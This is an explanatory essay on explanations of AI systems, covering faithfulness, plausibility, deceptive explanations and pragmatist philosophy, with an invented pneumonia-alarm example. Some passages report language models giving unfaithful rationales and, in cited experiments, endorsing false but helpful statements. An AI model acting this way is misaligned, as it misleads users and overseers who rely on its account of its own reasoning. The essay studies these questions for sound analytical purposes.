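# Useful but inaccurate explanations of AI systems: how they mislead, and what guards against it

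## What counts as an explanation of an AI system, and how one can be wrong

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why or how the system produced a particular output from a particular input, such as why a program turned down a loan application or flagged a chest X-ray as showing pneumonia. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for producing such accounts. People have wanted them since at least the 1970s, when the medical program MYCIN had a substantial explanation component (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*).

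An explanation can help its audience, by winning their trust or making a decision easier, and still misdescribe how the system reached its output. Researchers disagree about whether that is acceptable, partly because they use "a good explanation" to mean different things. For a medical system, it may mean an explanation that describes the system accurately, one that agrees with medical knowledge, or one that people like.

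### Why the model does not explain itself

Some models need no separate explanation. If a hospital score adds two points for fever and three for low oxygen, a doctor can redo the sum. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of learned numbers, and a doctor can't understand the network by reading them. Developers therefore build a simpler model that approximates the network and show people the simpler model instead.

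Such an account is a post-hoc explanation, produced after the output by a separate method or by the model itself when someone asks. Martens and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that the remedy for one opaque technology is another technical layer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (NLP is natural language processing), argue that an approximation loses information by definition, so the explanation must differ from the model on some inputs.

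Feature attribution is a post-hoc explanation that scores how much each input contributed to the output. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which treats the model as a black box. It makes many altered copies of the case at hand by removing parts of it (words from a text, patches from an image), runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates the real model f near this case, π defines what counts as near, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The method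 therefore balances faithfulness to the model against readability by definition. Ribeiro and colleagues require faithfulness only near the case, and they concede that if the model behaves very irregularly even there, a faithful explanation of this kind may not exist.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. It starts from the model's average prediction, φ₀, reveals the inputs one at a time and records how far each one moves the prediction. If two symptoms raise the prediction only in combination, the one revealed second gets credit for the whole rise, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The resulting scores, one for each of the m inputs, add up with φ₀ to the model's output: f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₘ. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one set of scores of this additive form meets three conditions: the sum matches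 the output, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score does not fall if its contribution grows or stays the same. The guarantee weakens in practice because exact computation is hard and common shortcuts assume that the inputs are independent. Fever and a shadow on the lung, for example, are not independent. LIME and SHAP can also disagree about the same prediction. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) say this is to be expected even when both are faithful, because they rest on different assumptions.

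A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output, with everything else held constant. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a loan applicant who was refused with an income of £30,000 but would have been accepted with £45,000. Ideally, the explanation gives the smallest change that flips the result, though Wachter and colleagues add that several different counterfactuals are often more helpful, since the applicant may be unable to make the smallest change. Counterfactual explanations do not require looking inside the model. They can be true but very incomplete, because each describes one way to change the result and leaves out the others.

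A rationale is an explanation that a language model writes in ordinary language, including any step-by-step reasoning it displays before an answer. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss an early version, in which a separate text generator learns from explanations that humans wrote. The generator learns to produce text that people find convincing, but nothing in its training ties that text to how the model being explained works. Current systems have the same gap. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive and still miss the intermediate computations that influenced the output.

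### Three questions about one alarm

An invented example separates the questions one can ask about any of these explanations. A model's score starts at zero, and the model raises a pneumonia alarm when the score goes above 0.45. For one patient, the type of scanner that took the X-ray adds 0.5, a shadow on the lung adds 0.2 and fever adds 0.1. The total is 0.8, so the alarm sounds. Suppose the doctor then hears either "the shadow raised the alarm" or "the scanner type raised the alarm".

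A faithful explanation correctly describes what in the model produced the output. One way to test faithfulness is erasure, which means removing the input that supposedly mattered and checking whether the decision changes. Without the shadow, the score is 0.6 and the alarm still sounds, but without the scanner type's contribution, the score is 0.3 and the alarm does not sound. The scanner type alone would have been enough to trigger the alarm, while the shadow and fever together would not. So "the shadow raised the alarm" is an unfaithful explanation, and a faithful one would name the scanner type.

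Faithfulness is harder to judge in real models than in this sum. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes many ways of measuring it that are not equivalent. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found.

The doctor can immediately judge whether the explanation is plausible, meaning that its audience finds it convincing. The shadow explanation is very plausible because a shadow is what a doctor would look for. But plausibility is no evidence of faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Experiments in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) are consistent with this. Training methods that made a model's explanations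 more plausible improved their faithfulness less consistently, and one method that could make the model more robust also made its explanations less faithful.

An explanation is incorrect when it misstates the world, here the medicine. A lung shadow is a sign of pneumonia, so the explanation that cites it is medically sensible. The explanation that cites the scanner type would be wrong if anyone took it as grounds for a diagnosis, because scanner type is not a sign of pneumonia. The fault is in the model, which relies on poor evidence, and a faithful explanation reproduces that mistake. Martens and colleagues make the same distinction in banking, between "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing medical AI, gives an example from imaging. An explanation that highlights the background of a scan would match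 the outline of the tumour badly but could still describe a flawed classifier correctly.

*Does it help the user decide?* That depends on the patient. If this one does have pneumonia, the unfaithful explanation, "the shadow", helps, because the doctor looks at the shadow, agrees and treats the patient. With the faithful explanation, "the scanner type", the doctor disregards the alarm and reads the X-ray afresh, and the hospital learns that its model is faulty.

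The shadow explanation puts later patients at risk. A patient with no shadow and no fever scores 0.5 on the same scanner, which sets off the alarm. If a patient has the same shadow and fever but is scanned on a machine that adds nothing to the score, the total is 0.3 and no alarm sounds. A doctor who believes that shadows raise alarms may find the lack of one reassuring. Following an AI system's advice when it is wrong is called overreliance, and here a sensible-sounding explanation would have encouraged it.

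A faithful explanation can still be unhelpful. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users could not understand algorithmically correct technical explanations. They wanted concrete examples and a link to the care context.

The scanner fault is invented, but it resembles what researchers call shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a coincidence in its training data instead of signs of disease. *RoentMod*, a study of chest X-ray models, lists several known shortcuts: markers on the image that reveal the care setting, the patient's age and sex, and devices such as pacemakers and tubes. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models that did well on new images from their own data source lost half their predictive performance on images from elsewhere, which suggests that they had relied on peculiarities of the source. *Discovery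 of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* describes the closest match to the invented case. As a hypothesis about its results, which it did not demonstrate, it proposes that if a hospital always uses one machine for its COVID-19 ward, and that machine leaves a recognisable signature, a model could use the signature to predict the diagnosis.

An attribution method will not always catch such a fault. The work on eye photographs in *Mask of Truth* showed that a model may focus on the correct region of the image but use the wrong feature within it. A doctor looking at the highlighted region would then see nothing wrong.

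### Misleading and deceptive explanations

A misleading explanation leaves its audience with a false belief, whatever its author intended. A deceptive explanation is a misleading one that somebody made or selected in order to mislead. Neither has to contain a false statement. "The shadow counted towards the score" is true of the invented patient, and a doctor who hears only that will still believe the wrong thing about the alarm. (Nor is every deliberate falsehood a deception: some philosophers defend idealisations, distortions that are meant to make what matters easier to see.)

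In *Explainability pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) define an "explainability pitfall" as a harmful effect that an explanation has even though nobody meant to manipulate anyone. They contrast pitfalls with dark patterns, which designers craft to trick users. In their experiment, three simulated robots took identical actions and differed only in how they explained them. One robot, included as a baseline, displayed only numbers that faithfully reported its internal estimates of how good each available action was, with no labels and no reason why one action rated higher than another. Participants with and without a background in AI put unwarranted faith in the numbers and took them as a sign of intelligence. Those without an AI background did so partly because they could not understand the numbers. Ehsan and Riedl add that a pitfall can become a dark pattern once someone knows about it. For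 example, a company could display manipulated numbers because people trust numbers.

*When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) covers the same subject in different terms, and uses "deception" for unintended cases as well. It attributes unintentional deception to the limits of a particular explanation method or to human factors, and divides intentional deception into fabrication, concealment and manipulation. The pneumonia alarm can illustrate the three intentional forms. A seller would be fabricating if its software showed a contribution of 0.6 from the shadow, and concealing if it showed the true 0.2 but left the scanner off the list. It might be manipulating if it tried several explanation methods and installed whichever one favoured the shadow. Martens and colleagues worry most about manipulation of this kind, because a provider that picks among many available explanations can still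 claim to be technically correct. They imagine a bank that tells a refused applicant which income, job tenure and loan amount would have secured approval, but withholds the equally true counterfactual that a man would have got the loan.

Tekkesinoglu's more useful addition is a grey area between accidentally and deliberately misleading explanations, where people know the limits of an explanation method and wilfully ignore or exploit them. For example, the seller of a medical AI system may know that its explanation method handles scanner type badly, but keep it because doctors like the results. An outside auditor would struggle to tell this from an honest choice of method.

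It is unclear whose intention would make a rationale deceptive. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, handles this by separating behavioural deception, which requires no goal, from strategic deception, which requires one. It classes after-the-fact rationalisations as behavioural. Under the stricter definition of deception, which requires intent, they are misleading, but deceptive only if someone made or chose them to mislead.

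### What people want explanations for

A pragmatic explanation is one chosen and judged by how well it serves a particular audience's purpose. Those purposes vary from person to person.

| Goal | Who mainly holds it | In the case of the pneumonia alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Checking an output | The user | The doctor decides whether to act on this alarm |
| Debugging | The developer | An engineer looks for faults such as the scanner effect |
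| Trust and adoption | The seller, and managers who introduce the system | Doctors keep using the alarm |
| Consent | The patient | The patient agrees to treatment, or refuses, knowing what the advice rests on |
| Contesting a decision | The patient, or anyone else a decision affects | The patient challenges a diagnosis or a refusal of care |

Martens and colleagues give a list of five purposes that overlaps with this one: accepting the system, justifying single decisions, detecting faulty reasoning, improving the model, and long-term learning. Wachter and colleagues start from the person affected by a decision, who may want to understand it, contest it, or find out what to change to get a better result next time. Neither list includes consent, though it is hard to leave out in medicine.

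These interests partly compete, as Martens and colleagues note, and they also differ in how faithful an explanation must be. Debugging requires a highly faithful one, because an engineer who is told that the shadow raised the alarm, when the scanner fault did, will leave the fault unfixed. A patient who contests a decision after being given the wrong reason for it will probably waste the effort.

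An explanation can help users check a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights words in a text as its supposed reasons for an answer. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the explanations that look better and so make better decisions, although every explanation is false about the model. The case is extreme, and building such a system would require knowing which answers were right. But they argue that any correlation between how convincing the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' performance, so better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful.

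Of the purposes an explanation can serve, gaining trust depends least on faithfulness. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, warn that research on which explanations people find satisfying can equally be used to produce deceptive ones. Alpsancar and Klenk (2026), in *The Risk of Manipulation and Deception in sXAI*, see a similar risk in conversational explanations (the "s" stands for "social"), because interaction and a human manner make a system look trustworthy whether or not its explanations are adequate.

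Ribeiro and colleagues wanted trust to follow from faithful explanations, and one of their experiments indicates that such explanations can lose a seller users' trust. They deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to label any animal on a snowy background a wolf. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it, but only 3 did after also seeing LIME's explanations. Doctors who learned about the scanner would presumably stop relying on the pneumonia model's alarm, while those told about the shadow would continue to rely on it. A seller who measured success only by use would therefore choose the shadow explanation.

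## The view that an explanation should be judged by its use to the audience

Philosophers who judge an explanation by its use mostly mean its use to the person who asked for it, not its use to a seller who picks the shadow explanation to keep doctors using the alarm. They argue that people explain things to somebody, for some purpose, so nobody can say whether an explanation is good without knowing who asked and what that person needs to do with the answer. This view is usually called pragmatism. Pragmatists disagree about how much truth an explanation needs, and several ask for more accuracy than one might expect.

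### An answer to someone's question

Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), analysed an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The same wording can ask different questions. "Why did the alarm sound for this patient?" may mean why this patient rather than the one in the next bed, or why today rather than yesterday. The setting also determines what kind of reason counts as an answer, since a doctor is probably asking about the lungs and an engineer about the software. The answer can still be false, because someone who says "because of the shadow" is claiming that there was a shadow and that it was the reason.

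Peter Achinstein argued in *The Nature of Explanation* (1983) that to explain something is to say something with the intention of making it understandable, and that the speaker must believe the answer is correct. A salesman who knows about the scanner but says "the shadow" is therefore only pretending to explain. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021) turned Achinstein's theory into software ("illocutionary" describes what a speaker does in saying something, such as promising or warning). Its hypothesis is that an explanatory tool becomes more usable as it answers more of its users' questions, including ones they haven't asked.

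A good argument for pragmatism is that one fact can have several true explanations. *Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) gives the example of the cheetah's speed, which can be explained by the animal's muscles and build, by the fast prey it has to catch, or by the series of species it descended from. All are valid, and which is best depends on who wants to know and why. But this argument only supports using the audience's purpose to choose among true explanations, and choosing a false one would need a further argument.

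### Páez on understanding without literal truth

Philosophers of science have traditionally required explanations to be true, a requirement they call factivity. Páez (2019) argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that explanations of a deep neural network can't meet this requirement. Someone could examine all the training data and every learned number in the network and still be unable to trace a particular decision to its causes. A true account of the network's general design is possible, but it wouldn't explain why the network raised an alarm for a given patient.

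Páez therefore proposes aiming for understanding instead, which he thinks people can gain from things that aren't literally true. His example is a subway map, whose designers change the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels to make the map easy to read, but have to get the number of lines, stations and intersections right. He thinks a simple model that approximates a neural network can help people understand it in a similar way. His argument resembles Catherine Elgin's and Michael Strevens's defenses of useful falsehoods in science.

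Páez answers the objection that a false account can't tell anyone why something happened. He discusses an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which a man believes that vandals burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring. The man clearly doesn't understand why it burned down. Páez's counterexample is an engineer who investigates a collapsed bridge using Newtonian physics. The physics is strictly speaking false, but it would be odd to say that the engineer can't understand the collapse.

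Both examples are convincing, and they don't conflict. Newton's errors are too small to matter to a bridge, but the homeowner is wrong about the one thing he wants to know. "The shadow raised the alarm" is wrong in the same way. So Páez's argument supports approximations that get the main cause right, but not the shadow explanation.

His premise may also be too weak to support his conclusion. Even when nobody can give a complete causal account of a decision, shorter true statements are often available, such as "without the scanner's contribution, the alarm would not have sounded". Páez would reply that such statements give only a functional understanding, a grasp of which inputs go with which outputs. He thinks this is too weak a basis for trust, because a pattern in past data may not hold in new data, and too weak for legal accountability when an unexpected decision harms someone. These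 concerns are a reason to want more than a short true statement, but not to accept a false one.

Páez himself asks for a good deal of accuracy. He wants a simplified model to be as faithful to the original as possible, with its limits fully disclosed, because a user who doesn't know where an approximation fails may be misled. He also wants its intended users to be able to understand it, given their expertise and the time they have, and he complains that researchers had entirely neglected the time. These aims are in tension, and he expects designers to balance them differently for different users. But he warns that explanations tailored to what users like and expect are prone to oversimplification and bias, and that misleadingly simple ones can lead to dangerous actions. He also distances himself from the older pragmatists, writing in a footnote that the theories of van Fraassen and Achinstein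 lack "any sort of objectivity".

### Explanatory pragmatism in medicine

Nyrup and Robinson keep the word "explanation" and define it by what it does for an audience. On their view, an explainer communicates information to an audience to give them some relevant understanding. They take understanding something to mean being able to draw the inferences a purpose requires. Mo can truthfully say he understands his fridge when he means that he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks, he says he doesn't understand it and wishes Jill were there, because the purpose is now to repair it.

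Their definition combines these ideas. An explainer can explain a phenomenon, such as a model or a single prediction, to an audience to the extent that the explainer can give the audience information that lets them draw the inferences about the phenomenon needed for the purposes that matter in their conversation. On this definition, calling a system explainable makes no sense without saying to whom and for what purpose.

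Nyrup and Robinson apply the definition to a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will recover consciousness within 12 months. It was 88% accurate on patients outside its training data, including some from a different hospital. It also correctly predicted the recovery of seven out of eight patients whom doctors had scored below the legal threshold for a family to withdraw life support. The developers had some justification for calling the model interpretable, since it is a weighted sum of only nine inputs, all of which mean something to a neuroscientist, such as the patient's age or the activity in a known brain network.

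That is plausibly enough for researchers, who can compare each input with earlier findings. It isn't enough for a physician deciding whether to introduce the model at a hospital with different patients, because she needs to infer whether the same correlations will hold there. The brain activity the model relies on also varies with depression, antidepressants and cognitive decline, and nobody knows how much these would disturb the predictions. If a blood test points to recovery and the model doesn't, a doctor at the bedside has to know whether the two are independent pieces of evidence, and she can't learn that from the nine weights.

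This is the best part of the case for pragmatism, because everyone can see how the model turns its inputs into a prediction, yet the physician still lacks what she needs. Judging explanations by their use adds a requirement here without relaxing any. Nyrup and Robinson also describe a sepsis-detection project in which clinicians didn't care what had caused the sepsis, since the treatment was the same whatever the cause. The clinicians wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had tested it and which decisions it was meant to support.

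Recent work mostly still judges explanations by both their accuracy and their usefulness. Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, argue that the quality of an explanation depends both on technical properties such as faithfulness and on how well it fits people's goals, tools and circumstances. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) describes the human-centred branch of explainable AI as a reaction against the assumption that technical fidelity is enough. In radiology, a 2026 proposal reported in *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI* lists both technical robustness and adaptation to users and the clinical task.

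Nyrup and Robinson admit that a false explanation can be good on their definition. They adapt an objection that Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised against van Fraassen in 1987. Suppose a system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the patient's relatives believe in astrology. If the explanation's only purpose is to let the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not, then an account of the positions of the stars is a good explanation in that conversation.

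Nyrup and Robinson think this is less radical than it sounds. Coherence is rarely the only purpose, and if the relatives also want a story that is at least partly true, the astrological one fails. A stricter definition of "explanation" wouldn't end the argument, because a believer in astrology would insist that the account is true. Offering the relatives only a coherent story can also be criticised morally, as paternalistic and possibly manipulative. They consider that a stronger objection than a dispute over the word "explanation".

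These replies work for astrology, where hardly anyone would defend the falsehood's purpose on its own. They work less well when a false statement serves a purpose everyone shares, such as choosing the better treatment.

### How a false sentence can lead to a better decision

Researchers who model conversation mathematically have shown how this can happen. They start from two rules that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for conversation: be truthful and be relevant. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, treat truthfulness as a matter of what the listener comes to believe and relevance as a matter of what the listener then does. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, use the same idea to study language models. In their version,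 a sentence u has two scores when the world is in state w and the listener has a set of options A:

- Honesty: T(u, w) = 1 if u is true, and −1 if it is false.
- Helpfulness: H(u, w, A) = Σ π(a | u, A) · R(a, w), summed over the options a in A.

R(a, w) is what option a is actually worth, and π(a | u, A) is the probability that the listener chooses it after hearing u. The listener chooses based on what she believes the options are worth, but the score depends on what they are actually worth, so a false sentence can score well if it pushes her towards the right option. A speaker's overall utility is λH + (1 − λ)T, where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to helpfulness.

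The two scores differ in this invented example. A clinician has to choose between treatments X and Y and has time to hear one sentence, which can give the value of only one treatment. The true values are 1 for X and 0 for Y, but she thinks they are 0 and 1.5. She takes the sentence literally, keeps her other beliefs, and picks whichever treatment then looks better, tossing a coin if they look equal.

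The false sentence "X is worth 2" makes X look better than Y, so she chooses X and the patient gets 1. The true sentence "Y is worth 0" makes both treatments look worthless, and the coin toss yields 0.5 on average. The other true sentence, "X is worth 1", raises her opinion of X, but not above 1.5, so she chooses Y and the patient gets 0.

The false sentence is the most helpful one. Whether a speaker should say it depends on λ. For the false sentence, the overall utility is λ − (1 − λ) = 2λ − 1. For "Y is worth 0", it is 0.5λ + (1 − λ) = 1 − 0.5λ. The first is larger only if λ is above 0.8, so on this scale a speaker has to care four times as much about helpfulness as about honesty before the lie pays. (The exact threshold depends on the units in which one measures the treatments.)

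Now suppose the clinician remembers what she heard and later has to choose between X and referring a patient to a specialist, which she correctly believes is worth 1.5. If she believes X is worth 2, she chooses X, and the patient gets 1. If she heard either true sentence instead, she refers the patient, who gets 1.5.

| What the clinician hears | True? | Result when she chooses between X and Y | Result when she chooses between X and referral |
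|---|---|---|---|
| "X is worth 2" | No | 1 | 1 |
| "Y is worth 0" | Yes | 0.5 on average | 1.5 |
| "X is worth 1" | Yes | 0 | 1.5 |

Let p be the share of her choices that are between X and referral. The false sentence yields 1 whatever p is. "Y is worth 0" yields 0.5(1 − p) + 1.5p = 0.5 + p, and it is the better of the two true sentences whenever p is below 1. The false sentence is therefore better than both true ones only when p is below 0.5. An inaccurate explanation is useful relative to the decisions somebody chose it for, so a claim that it is useful is incomplete unless it names those decisions.

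The shadow explanation of the pneumonia alarm has the same limit. It helped with the patient who had pneumonia, but relying on it for later patients is risky.

The example also depends heavily on the limit of one sentence. If the clinician hears both true values, she chooses X over Y and referral over X, and her patients get 1 and 1.5. In the first choice they do as well as they would with the false sentence, and in the second they do better. The limit is plausible, since a busy doctor has limited time, but a designer who wants to justify a false explanation should first check whether a slightly longer true one would do.

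Simulations suggest that the example isn't a fluke. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) simulated a world of nine objects. Each object's value was the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and a speaker could make a claim to a listener about the value of one colour or shape. Speakers who wanted only to give accurate beliefs chose at random among true claims, and their listeners earned 0.54 on average. Speakers who wanted the listener to do well in one particular choice among three objects told the truth only 36% of the time. Their listeners earned 1.28 in that choice, but an average of 0.52 when they used the same beliefs across all possible choices of three.

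Sumers and colleagues then had the helpful speakers plan for all nine objects at once. These speakers told the truth 53% of the time, and their listeners earned 0.95 on average across the possible choices. When such a speaker always picked the best available sentence, the sentence was always true and the listener earned 1.28. This gives pragmatists some support, since true but irrelevant sentences did badly, and concern for the listener's decisions made the speaker honest once it covered enough of them. But this was a simulation in which the listener took sentences literally and the speaker already knew everything.

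People don't follow either rule strictly. In experiments by Sumers, Ho and colleagues, participants considered both truth and the listener's decision, and when the two conflicted they traded one off against the other by degrees. Liu and colleagues found something similar in language models of early 2024. They had seven models play a tour guide advising tourists on which mushrooms to pick. Asking a model to reason before answering often made it more helpful and less honest, and in one model, LLaMA 2, the estimated λ rose from 0.56 to 0.80. Training on human approval raised both honesty and helpfulness in the two models where Liu and colleagues could compare. By default, GPT-4 Turbo refused to endorse false but helpful sentences, but it endorsed some of them when told to care only about being helpful. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. Still, the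 GPT-4 Turbo result suggests that instructing a model to make its explanations as helpful as possible could lead it to include false statements.

### Whose goals count

All of these calculations assume that the speaker wants what is good for the listener. Suppose instead that the company that makes treatment X supplies the sentence and earns money each time a clinician chooses X. "X is worth 2" is then the best sentence for the company in both choices, although the patient loses 0.5 in the second. The company has no reason to stop saying it, whatever the value of p.

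A well-meaning speaker can have a milder version of this problem. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues also simulated speakers who decided in advance which option was best and tried only to get the listener to choose it. When planning for all nine objects, these speakers told the truth 44% of the time, and their listeners earned 0.75 on average, compared with 0.95 for listeners whose speakers cared about the value of every option. A hospital is in much the same position if it chooses explanations to get its doctors to follow a model's recommendation.

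Nyrup and Robinson argue that the function of an explanation is to improve the audience's understanding. They call using explanations to mislead people, or to manipulate them into trusting the explainer, "parasitic", in the way that lying is parasitic on the general expectation that people tell the truth. On their view, the company is exploiting the practice of explaining, and its success doesn't make its explanation good.

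When no one is cheating, it is harder to say whose purposes should count. Nyrup and Robinson argue that the relevant purposes are the ones that matter to the people discussing whether the system is explainable, who may be regulators or ethicists, and not simply whatever the audience wants. This can help patients, because an ethicist can say that patients ought to be able to contest a diagnosis, and find the explanations inadequate for that, even if no patient has asked. But it also means that in a meeting about how to get doctors to use the alarm, an explanation would be judged by whether it helps get them to use it.

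They accept this and say that their framework is neutral about which purposes matter. They think it helps by forcing people to state their purposes, so that others can object. This does help when people are candid. A hospital would probably reject an explanation if the seller said "we chose this one because it keeps doctors using the alarm". But a seller has no reason to say so, and the definition alone gives the hospital no way to find out. Pragmatists need a separate moral argument about whose purposes come first, as Nyrup and Robinson acknowledge.

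### Consenting to a false explanation

One possible solution is to ask for the audience's consent. Passengers know that a subway map distorts distances, and they don't feel deceived by it. Similarly, a doctor could agree to receive simplified explanations, as long as she knows that they are simplified and where they fail. Páez's demand for openness about limits is roughly this condition, and it seems a fair basis for consent.

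It doesn't work for "X is worth 2", which helps only because the clinician takes it literally. If she has agreed to hear exaggerated values and learns to halve them, she will take X to be worth 1, less than the 1.5 she expects from Y, and choose Y. The speaker could then exaggerate more, but she could also discount more. She could instead agree to hear whatever leads to the best choice, without knowing which sentences are false. But then she can't tell when she is using a false belief in a decision it wasn't meant for, such as the referral decision.

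Patients are in a weaker position than clinicians because the decision is about their own bodies and they can rarely check what they are told. Nyrup and Robinson cite the widely accepted principle that patients should receive truthful information about their condition and the basis for medical decisions that affect them. A patient who agrees to treatment because of a false explanation has not agreed to what is actually happening, even if the treatment is the right one.

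They don't treat the principle as absolute. They write that one could argue the priority with a terminally ill patient is to help the patient tell a meaningful story about the end of life, and they want their framework to leave room for that argument without endorsing it. But a doctor can at least ask such a patient how much she wants to hear, which isn't possible with the later patients whose scans a doctor will read while believing that shadows trigger the alarm.

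## The view that high-stakes decisions should not rest on inaccurate explanations

Those later patients are the main reason many researchers reject false explanations in fields such as medicine and criminal justice, where mistakes do serious harm. When a model is right, a doctor who follows it does well with any explanation or none. An explanation matters most when the model is wrong, because it can show her that the alarm rests on poor evidence. An explanation chosen because it sounds convincing fails in those cases, since it sounds just as convincing when the model is wrong.

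For example, suppose the pneumonia alarm is right 80% of the time. If every alarm comes with the explanation "the shadow raised the alarm", a doctor who hears it still has an 80% chance of facing a correct alarm. Suppose instead that a faithful method gives the scanner type as the reason for 60% of false alarms and 10% of correct ones. Out of 100 alarms, that is 12 of the 20 false ones and 8 of the 80 correct ones, so a doctor who hears "the scanner type" knows that the alarm has only a 40% chance of being right.

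Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation describes the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. They also object to grading explanations against the reasons people give for the correct answer. A model that gets a case wrong may have reasons that no person would offer, and a faithful explanation has to include them.

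### When people grade explanations

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, warned early on about choosing explanations by human preference. Herman distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user. Herman isn't against all persuasion, since even shortening an explanation so that people can follow it counts as persuasive.

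Herman's worry is about testing explanation methods on users. People trust and understand a model better when it matches what they already expect. If those expectations are wrong, a method can score better by matching them, even as it becomes less faithful to the model. Herman expects publication to make this worse, because researchers publish the methods that score well with users and other researchers copy them. After a few rounds, the field may have selected for agreement with users without anyone deciding to. Herman ran no experiment to test this prediction.

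Herman proposes two remedies. In the first, a developer fits the most faithful explanation the format allows, perhaps a decision tree 40 levels deep, and only then cuts it to 10 levels. In the second, the developer explicitly accounts for the user's expectations by adding the term C · Σ(y_user − y_expl)² to the formula minimised when fitting the explanation. Here y_user is what the user expects, y_expl is what the explanation gives, and C, between 0 and 1, is how strongly users trust their own judgement over the explanation.

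Herman applies the formula to predictions, but its effect is easier to see on the contributions to the pneumonia score. Suppose the doctor expects the shadow to contribute 0.6 and the scanner type nothing, when the true figures are 0.2 and 0.5. An explanation that minimises its squared distance from the truth plus C times its squared distance from her expectations will give each input a contribution of (true + C × expected)/(1 + C). At C = 0, these are the true figures. At C = 1, the shadow gets 0.4 and the scanner type 0.25. The shadow ranks above the scanner type once C exceeds 0.5. If a developer writes C down, others can ask the developer to justify it. Tuning a method on user ratings can also distort its explanations towards what users expect, but without a number to check.

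Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, question whether the listener wants to be persuaded at all. Persuasion is a goal of the explainer. The person who asks wants to understand how the model decided, and can then judge for herself whether its steps are convincing. When the model is wrong, they see the choice between a faithful explanation and a persuasive one as the difference between an innocent mistake and an intentional lie, and they conclude that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue. (A lie needs an intention, which here would have to be that of the developers who made the system persuasive.)

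Nyrup and Robinson, who also condemn manipulation, could accept most of this. There is more disagreement, even among critics of inaccurate explanations, about what to do when nobody can give a faithful one. Some of these critics want to replace black boxes with models that people can understand, while others would keep the black boxes and rely on performance tests.

### Rudin's argument for models that people can read

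Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret, and by an explanation Rudin means a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of its behaviour. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. If an explanation matched the black box completely, it would be the same model in readable form, and nobody would need the original.
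2. People do need the original, so the explanation must differ from it somewhere.
3. Users can't know for certain where. An explanation that is correct 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time.
4. So they can't trust the explanation, or the black box it explains.
5. Readable models exist that are about as accurate, so high-stakes decisions should use those.

Steps 1 and 2 work for explanations as Rudin defines them, because these give an output for every input. They don't work for counterfactual explanations, which can be true of the black box itself. Rudin replies that counterfactuals aren't enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because they don't help a user combine the model's output with information the model lacks. That may be right, but it doesn't show that counterfactual explanations are inaccurate.

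An example elsewhere in Rudin's paper shows that step 3 overstates how often explanations are faithful. COMPAS is a secret program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of it that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't depend on race except through those correlations. Two models can make the same predictions in different ways, so 90% agreement doesn't mean that 90% of the explanations are faithful, and it's possible that none are.

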